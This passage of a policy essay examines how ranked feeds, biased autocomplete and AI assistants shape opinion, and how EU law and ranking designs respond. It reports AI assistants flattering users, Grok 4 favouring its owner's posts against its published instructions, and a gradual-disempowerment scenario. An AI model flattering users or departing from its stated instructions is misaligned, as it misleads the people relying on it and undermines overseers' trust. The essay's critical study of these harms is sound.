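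Of the three, the assistant may have the strongest influence on a person's life. It looks the most innocent because the user asks for its advice and knows where the advice comes from. But some people appear to have ended relationships partly because Claude told them that a partner was manipulative, whereas a feed seldom leads anyone to do something so drastic the same day. A user could ask a friend for a second opinion, but the more she trusts the assistant, the less reason she sees to do so. A test that looks only for hidden intentions will miss this influence, because nobody planned what the assistant would say, and the company that trained it may never see the conversation.

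In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that it is legally unclear who is responsible in such cases. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They claim that these systems now function as centres of power, not that they are conscious or deserve rights.

Lazar takes the opposite view, arguing that, at least for now, a relation between a person and a bot is ultimately a relation with the people who design and run it. This seems the safer starting point for questions of blame. OpenAI's staff chose the signals that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and could change them. If the law treated the assistant as an actor in its own right, its maker might find it easier to shift blame onto it.

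### Steering one person or steering a crowd

People who fear mind control worry that an influence could reliably control an individual, while people who fear a stolen election worry that it could have a reliable effect across a large group. An influence can have that group effect even if it is useless for controlling any one person.

The effects of X's ranked feed and the biased autocomplete are too small to call control over a person. The ranked feed moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who switched the algorithm on would have more conservative opinions than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the feed had no effect. For the biased autocomplete, which had a larger effect, the figure is roughly 61, assuming answers varied by a plausible amount.

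With 10,000 people on each feed, chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 0.014 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.12 would stand out clearly. If the estimate is right and the effect hasn't worn off, an owner who knew of it could count on moving the group's average opinion without knowing whether any particular member would change their mind. Moving the average could be enough to win a close vote, although events or a rival's efforts could push opinion back the other way.

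### The case that the fear is overstated

The strongest claims about platforms' power came before the best measurements of it. Yeung called hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful" in an article that first appeared in 2016. Later experiments on feeds found modest political effects or none. A conversation with a persuasive AI had a larger effect, but it mostly faded.

Some of the most alarming claims also began as sales talk. Susser and colleagues recount that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed it could use people's social media activity and online quizzes to build advertisements for particular personality types. They also describe an internal Facebook document, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, about the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure. Companies that sell advertising benefit when clients believe such claims, and critics who repeat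 them as fact help promote those companies. Even a persuasive AI gained very little persuasiveness from having a profile of each person. A platform's hold on people may depend less on insight into their minds than on practical advantages, such as coming installed on their phones or already being used by their friends.

That answers the claim that companies can make people believe anything, but some exploitation requires much less influence. Susser and colleagues give the example of a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people desperate for money. They already want cash, so the advertisement only has to reach them at a bad moment.

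People also adapt, as podcasters seem to have done when they dropped "delve". They often push back when they feel that someone is limiting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects this to affect how societies receive AI. Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens as saying that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark", which implies that publicity weakens them. But awareness is not always enough, since warnings didn't protect people from biased autocomplete.

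The most basic objection is that all culture is mediated. Nobody chooses their first language or works out their values alone, and people have always formed opinions with the help of priests, teachers, newspapers and friends. An LLM could be seen as one more way of organising what other people have written, like a library catalogue. If everyone's beliefs are shaped by outside influences, then evidence that a platform shaped somebody's beliefs proves very little. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises a similar problem with the word "amplification". Measuring amplification against a baseline feed treats that feed as neutral, though it may have problems of its own.

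The essay answers this question by looking at what an algorithm has replaced. Vote counting, peer review and drug approval also filter information, but people developed them over a long time to give others good reasons to trust the result. Someone who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter, and many posts in her feed agreed, has relied on a system built for another purpose. This is a better complaint than simply saying that platforms influence people, because it can be checked case by case and doesn't assume there was a time when nobody influenced anyone.

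The sceptics' evidence counts most heavily against Zuboff and Yeung, whose accounts depend on platforms being good at changing behaviour. It also matters for domination, because people can dominate others without using their power, but they must actually have it. Owners' power over the public is much less certain than their power over their products, which is well established. When xAI rewrote Grok's instructions, it showed that an owner can quickly change what an assistant writes, but not that the new answers changed readers' minds.

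### Losing influence without a controller

A culture can also move in a direction that nobody chose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The New Control Society* (2025) gives professional basketball as one example. Twenty years ago, the 200 most common shot locations were spread across the court. They now form a thin ring at the three-point line and a cluster near the hoop. No authority ordered this change, and presumably it happened because teams worked out which shots yielded the most points and their rivals had to follow or lose.

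Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that something similar could happen to whole societies. Their position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presents an argument rather than a new experiment. The argument depends on roughly the following premises.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and participation.
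2. AI will become able to replace much of that work and participation, and competition will encourage organisations to let it.
3. A system that no longer needs people will respond to them less, even if they keep their votes and their wallets.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, because money affects politics and culture, and culture affects both.
5. People won't stop the process before it becomes permanent.

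Readers of a local newspaper have open control over it because they can cancel their subscriptions. Its reporters, who live in the town, have a form of control that hardly anyone thinks about, because they can refuse to write something they know is false. Suppose AI then writes the stories, and most of the paper's income comes from AI assistants that pay to summarise them. The paper would no longer need the reporters and would barely need the subscribers. It may become cheaper and even more accurate, but the town would have less say in it, even if nobody intended that.

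Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture as a whole. Songs, jokes and political slogans have so far depended on people to invent, choose and pass them on. If AI systems increasingly do all three, culture could drift towards whatever spreads well among machines. It hasn't drifted far yet. People still write most of the web and make most of the decisions about what is worth sharing, though feed algorithms already make some of them.

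Pensioners in many democracies have a great deal of political power even though they no longer work, which suggests that people might keep their influence when nobody needs their work. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, in states that depend on those workers. Their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

### Would people let it happen?

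The weakest premise is that people won't stop the process in time. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would not react to its own decline. People have reacted before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

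He also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union has strict rules and strong protection for workers, China's government tightly controls its companies and public debate, and the United States leaves far more to business. They will probably end up with different arrangements, and some could copy what works elsewhere, or at least see what to avoid.

The historical examples offer only limited reassurance. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If a studio could make the same films without writers, a walkout would put little pressure on it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change. They also expect an AI-equipped security force to make revolts harder.

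So the objection succeeds only if resistance comes early, while governments and companies still depend on people. Jedlička thinks it might come early, because people respond to what they expect as well as to events. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before any such system exists. He thinks this break could bring serious conflict between groups that live off AI and groups that have lost out to it.

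People may find it hardest to react in time when AI changes their culture. Workers who lose their jobs know it has happened and can often name who is responsible, but people who get slightly more of their jokes, news and opinions from machines each year have no particular moment to object and no employer to strike against.

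## What can societies do, and which measures work?

The evidence is stronger for changing how a platform works for everyone than for warning users or giving them a setting they can turn on or off, though the measured benefits are small. The European Union has passed some of the most detailed laws on the subject, which mostly require companies to explain their systems, assess them and let others examine them. It is easier to confirm that a company has filed a report than that its users are better off.

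### A switch and an explanation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people some control over recommender systems, its term for software that selects or orders content, such as feed algorithms. In the Council of the EU's 2022 text, Article 27 requires online platforms to state in plain language which criteria matter most in their rankings, and why. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. In the final Act, Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

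The required explanation may not tell users much. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that companies don't have to disclose every criterion, and that search engines are exempt from Article 27. Fuller disclosure can also confuse people. When X published its weights, many readers wrongly concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes.

A more serious limitation is that the Article 38 switch probably can't undo an influence that has already taken hold. In the X experiment, turning off the ranked feed didn't reverse the political shift that turning it on had caused. The switch might do more for new users, who could start with the other feed and avoid the influence altogether. But Article 38 doesn't say which feed must be the default, and about three-quarters of the people in the experiment were already using the ranked one when it began.

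A right to switch is still worth having because it lets people reject a platform owner's ranking without losing contact with their friends. This limits the owner's power over them, even if the average user's opinions stay the same.

Warnings have worked less well, and didn't stop biased autocomplete from changing writers' opinions, whether people read them before or after writing. Telling people that an assistant may be biased or mistaken doesn't help them recognise a particular biased sentence. Rewards and instant feedback did help people reject an assistant's wrong answers, but a platform can rarely offer either for questions about politics or relationships.

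### Making companies look for harm

The Digital Services Act's heavier duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks of their services at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems and any foreseeable harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights or mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing how they rank content.

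A large platform could measure some of these risks far better than any outsider. If it gave a new ranking to a random group of users, then surveyed 10,000 of them and 10,000 people who still had the old one, it would usually detect a shift in opinion of about 0.04 standard deviations, a third the size of the shift on X. Companies already compare versions of their products in this way to see which one people use more. But Article 34 doesn't require them to run such an experiment, so a company can write an assessment without finding out whether its feed changes anyone's views.

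As a check on these assessments, Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The company pays for it, but the auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to respond, and it may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

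These rules resemble the ones for financial audits, where auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine. But financial auditors have had generations to agree on what counts as a profit, while there is no agreement yet on how much a feed may affect public debate before the effect becomes a systemic risk. An auditor can therefore be much more confident that a company followed a sensible procedure than that it reached the right conclusion.

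### Letting outsiders check

Under Article 40, the Commission and national regulators can demand data from very large services to check that they obey the Act. They can also require platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. If "testing" includes the experiments companies run on their own users, this could be one of the most useful powers in the Act, because companies may already have answers that outsiders have spent years looking for.

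Researchers can apply for access too. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or what companies do about them. A company has 15 days to object to a request on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create serious risks to security or trade secrets. The national regulator then decides. A separate rule gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on the service.

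Verfassungsblog (2023) expected researchers' work to add scrutiny beyond companies' risk assessments and to give auditors material to use. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues more cautiously that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends on how oversight bodies apply them. That seems right, because a regulator with a few dozen specialists can't read everything that a company with thousands of engineers can send it.

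Early enforcement shows that these rules are useful but address influence only indirectly. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It objected to X's blue check marks, which it considered deceptive, to the poor quality of X's advertising archive, and to barriers that kept researchers from public data. The fine didn't concern the political effects of X's ranking. Better access for researchers could help establish what those effects are, but would not by itself correct them.

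Data access also doesn't let researchers change anyone's feed, so it can't replace a randomised experiment. Researchers can run one without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds. But *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) points out that researchers have increasingly little access to the posts a platform considered but didn't send. An extension can't move a thoughtful post to the top if the platform has already left it out.

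### Do these rules cover AI assistants?

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition well. An assistant that searches the web could more plausibly count as a search engine, which would subject it to some of the law's duties.

| Duty in the DSA | Social network | Search engine |
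| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the main ranking criteria (Article 27) | Yes | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | If very large | If very large |
| Pay for an independent yearly audit (Article 37) | If very large | If very large |
| Offer a version without profiling (Article 38) | If very large | If very large |
| Give researchers access to data (Article 40) | If very large | If very large |

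If the Commission designated an AI assistant as a very large search engine, its owner would have to assess whether it misled voters. If the assistant also counted as using a recommender system, the owner would have to offer a version without profiling, which could mean answers that ignore what the assistant remembers about the user. Personal tailoring added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments, so this option may matter less for elections than for people who regularly ask an assistant about personal matters, such as their marriage.

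The law is clearer when a company builds an assistant into its own social network. Grok posts its replies publicly on X, and Article 34 of the DSA covers a platform's "related systems" as well as its feed. X should therefore have to include Grok's replies in its risk assessment, even if a separate Grok app falls outside the DSA.

### Banning manipulation

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in general, including those that run feeds or assistants. It bans "subliminal techniques" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also causes significant harm, according to SAIG's overview of the article. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

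Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires an intention to influence someone, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European ban can apply without one. The ban's wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, supports this reading because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A company might therefore be liable for manipulation it discovered in its product and left in place, though it could still argue that the word "purposefully" in the ban requires intent.

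Few of the influences that researchers have measured would clearly break this law. The Commission's guidelines describe subliminal techniques as stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, such as images flashed during a video, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Biased autocomplete, by contrast, is fully visible. If a company secretly tuned it to favour the death penalty, a regulator could call that deceptive, but would also have to show that people had behaved differently and that significant harm had followed, and a half-point change on a five-point opinion scale is not evidence of either.

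If a sycophantic assistant encouraged someone to stop taking essential medicine, the harm would be obvious, but the company could reply that it never set out to manipulate anyone. The ban therefore seems best suited to flagrant cases with identifiable victims. It also mentions groups, so a regulator could try to argue that swinging an election significantly harmed a group. To win, the regulator would need much better evidence of changed votes than any experiment on feeds or assistants has produced.

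### Dependence and designs that are hard to put down

Two proposals that the Commission made in late 2026 address features that keep people using a service. Neither is law yet.

The EU KIDS Act, presented on 17 September, would keep children under 13 off social networks and require 13- and 14-year-olds to use accounts managed by a parent. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, it would also limit addictive or manipulative features and how chatbots use their memory of earlier conversations with a child. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* He asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for harm that may take a long time to appear.

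The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up assistants for two weeks suggests a partial test of whether a companion feature is harmful. A company could randomly pause the feature for some users and check whether they sleep better, see friends more often or become distressed. Missing the feature wouldn't necessarily mean it was harmful, since people also miss their friends. Parents and ethics boards might object to withdrawing support from lonely teenagers for an experiment. Two weeks is also a short time to study effects that may take a year to develop.

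The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults as well. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), digital products that foreseeably encourage compulsive or excessive use would have to let people turn off autoplay, unrelated notifications, rewards for frequent use, and simulated relationships that encourage them to keep using the product. The proposal would also ban "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive or manipulate people, such as fake notifications.

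An off switch is more likely to work here than with political opinions, because someone who turns off autoplay can stop watching the same evening. But people struggling with a habit have to find the switch themselves. Turning features like autoplay off by default would reach more of them.

The proposal also covers assistants that buy things for people. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would require an assistant that could earn a payment for proposing a purchase to disclose this and ask the user to confirm, even if the user had told it to buy without asking. The same would apply if the assistant's provider had any other conflict of interest with the seller. The rule is well aimed because users can't detect such payments themselves, but a regulator can look for them in a company's accounts. It wouldn't stop an assistant from favouring its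 owner's politics, which involves no payment.

The Commission could enforce the new rules by inspecting companies, demanding explanations of their algorithms and fining them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*. As of 4 December, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

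Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued during the consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms. Their argument is reasonable for social networks, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It is weaker for assistants and other services that may not count as platforms. The new rules would cover these services if they sell to consumers in the EU.

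### Ranking posts by agreement across divides

A feed that adds up everyone's reactions can favour posts that one group loves and another hates. "Bridging" algorithms instead rank posts higher when groups that usually disagree both approve of them. In a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups, 90% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users approve of post A, while 45% of each group approve of post B. A has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%, but B ranks first if the feed uses the lower of the two groups' approval rates, 45% to 10%.

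X uses this idea in Community Notes, which lets users write short corrections or explanations that can appear below a post. Other users rate whether a note is helpful, and the software fits their ratings to a formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates a viewpoint score for each rater and note from the pattern of ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. If the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1, then a note that one side rates 1 and the other rates 0 fits a helpfulness score of 0 and a viewpoint score of 0.5. Another note that both sides rate 0.9 fits a helpfulness score of 0.4 and a viewpoint score of 0. Only the second note is likely to appear, and extra votes from one side won't do much to help the first.

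This makes it hard for X's staff or a partisan crowd to decide which corrections people see. But a note can't appear until enough people have rated it, and by then a false post may have spread. If the two sides disagree about a fact, an accurate note may never win enough support from both. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) describes such algorithms on X and on Polis, a site for public consultation, as having had "varying success". In the paper's own test on news comments, putting constructive and curious comments first made people see the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

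The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, gives the best evidence on what such rankings do in ordinary use. Judges chose three of the five alternative rankings from researchers' competition entries, and the organisers chose the other two.

| Alternative ranking | What it did | Effect on the polarisation index, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promote constructive posts | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
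| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took conservative positions | No clear effect |
| Cross-party approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | No clear effect |
| Add news | Added reports from 95 reliable and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

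Ranking by cross-party approval, the closest of these alternatives to Community Notes, had no clear effect on its own. It may still have had a small effect, since each alternative had only about 1,300 to 1,450 users and all five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation. The estimates for the first two rankings were also too similar to show that demoting toxic posts made the difference.

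Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones looks like the best of the five. It was one of the two that reduced polarisation, and its users didn't report significantly worse experiences. Users who got extra news did report significantly worse experiences, by 0.068 standard deviations, and they didn't learn measurably more about current events. Some may have found the news depressing. The posts that challenged stereotypes were almost as unpopular.

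Across all five rankings, people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, so the gap narrowed partly because they liked their own side less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much hostility comes from loyalty to one's own side.

These rankings have an effect of 1.5 points, while one-off exercises to reduce hostility average 5.4 points on the same kind of scale, according to research that Stray and colleagues cite. But a platform could give a new ranking to everyone and keep it running indefinitely. If only 5% of users installed a tool with a 1.5-point effect, the average gap across all users would narrow by less than 0.1 points. If the company changed its default instead, it would also reach the other 95%, including people who would never have looked for a less hostile feed.

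### Letting someone else supply the feed

Users could also choose someone other than the platform's owner to rank the posts they see. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users or organisations. A birdwatching club could run one feed and a newspaper another, and the network's owner couldn't change either feed's ranking by adjusting its own formula.

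Some tools let people set the ranking themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions one by Kolluri and colleagues that uses LLMs to reorder a feed by the values the user chooses from a set of 78, such as wisdom and usefulness. Few people will want to adjust 78 settings, so most would probably use a version that a friend or an organisation they trust has set up.

More choice wouldn't necessarily make feeds less partisan. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry, but fewer came from the other political side. People might also choose a feed built by a campaign group whose methods are no easier to inspect than X's. The case for outside feeds is therefore more about who holds power than about any proven effect on people's beliefs.

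Platforms can make outside feeds difficult to build. The DSA lets users choose among the rankings a platform offers, but its articles on recommender systems don't require the platform to accept rankings from anyone else. If the platform doesn't cooperate, an outside ranking has to rely on something like a browser extension, which can access only the posts the platform has already selected and doesn't work in phone apps. Cooperation can create a privacy problem, because the ranking's supplier may receive data about a user's friends, who never agreed to share it.

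A recent American case could help suppliers of tools that reorder users' feeds. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to the law firm William Fry, an appeals court cancelled the injunction in August 2026, holding that under a federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. Courts might treat a tool that reorders a feed at the user's request the same way, since it also acts on the user's behalf. But the decision concerned shopping and the evidence in that one case, and a platform could still object on other grounds, such as its terms of service.

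### Assistants that leave some thinking to the user

An assistant could ask for the user's own answer first, give a hint, or offer the best case against the user's view. The maths tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did to pupils' test results, which is good evidence for this approach in schools. The same approach would be irritating in an emergency and pointless for someone who only wants a train time.

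Commercial pressure works against AI tools that hold back a verdict. People gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or making decisions for them, so a company whose tool held back could get lower ratings, and its users could easily switch to a rival that answered at once. Schools and employers are better placed to insist on tools that hold back, because they can choose the software and supervise some of the work.

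*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader standards for assistants that people rely on for knowledge. It says developers should be able to demonstrate an assistant's competence, others should be able to show when it is wrong, and the assistant should behave as a conscientious source would. It also calls for technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. These are proposals, and all the paper's authors work for Google, which sells an assistant. Records of origin would still help users check an answer.

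OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that instruct their models not to manipulate people. Outsiders can judge the companies against these documents, but the documents aren't evidence that the models follow them. Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, even though its published instructions were to look for sources representing all sides. To check how models behave, independent testers would need to repeat the same questions after every update. Ideally they would include long conversations, since a model that doesn't flatter someone in its first answer might do so by its twentieth.

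### When the regulator gains the influence

A government that can regulate how platforms influence people gains some influence itself. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, combine protection for users with state control. They require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations, much as Article 38 of the DSA does. They also require companies to promote mainstream values and to register with the authorities any algorithm that could sway public opinion. These requirements give the state a say in what users see if they leave the recommendations on.

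European law contains nothing like the duty to promote official values, but critics can point to parts of the DSA that give officials considerable discretion. Somebody has to decide what counts as a negative effect on "civic discourse" under Article 34. Article 36 lets the Commission require very large services to act during a serious threat to public security or health, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it, and the Commission must publish its decision. The company chooses the measures, which can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. These conditions do limit the Commission's power, but governments have often been tempted to treat events that embarrassed them as crises.

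In the United States, the constitution's guarantee of free speech may limit how far laws can control what platforms show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a company that selects and orders posts by its own content standards is making editorial choices, which the guarantee protects. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

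X's ranking falls between those categories, because it relies on predictions of users' behaviour but people at X set the weights. It is therefore unclear whether American courts would uphold a law that set how much a reply should count. The ruling leaves a platform's owner free to choose the political balance he prefers for its feed, and makes it harder for a state government to impose one.

Legislators can reduce the danger by regulating procedure and leaving viewpoints alone. A duty to offer a second feed, disclose a payment or answer a researcher's request works the same way whichever party is in power, but a duty to reduce polarisation does not. For example, the ranking that worked best in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge demotes moral outrage, and a government could use the same method against people who are outraged at it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious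 ethical and political questions, and write that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it. The risk of misuse is a good reason for lawmakers to be slow to require such rankings and to let platforms and users adopt them by choice.

Procedural rules also need a body to enforce them, and that body can favour one side by choosing whom to investigate. Giving some of the work to auditors, courts and university researchers makes favouritism harder, because a minister would have to influence all of them. It also slows enforcement. An investigation that takes two years may end after the company has replaced the algorithm it was about.

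Competition would make each of these powers less dangerous. If ten organisations supplied feeds for the same network, neither its owner nor a government could change what everyone saw by pressuring one company. The suppliers would have to be independent, however. If most of them ranked posts with the same company's language model, the owner or a government could pressure that company instead.
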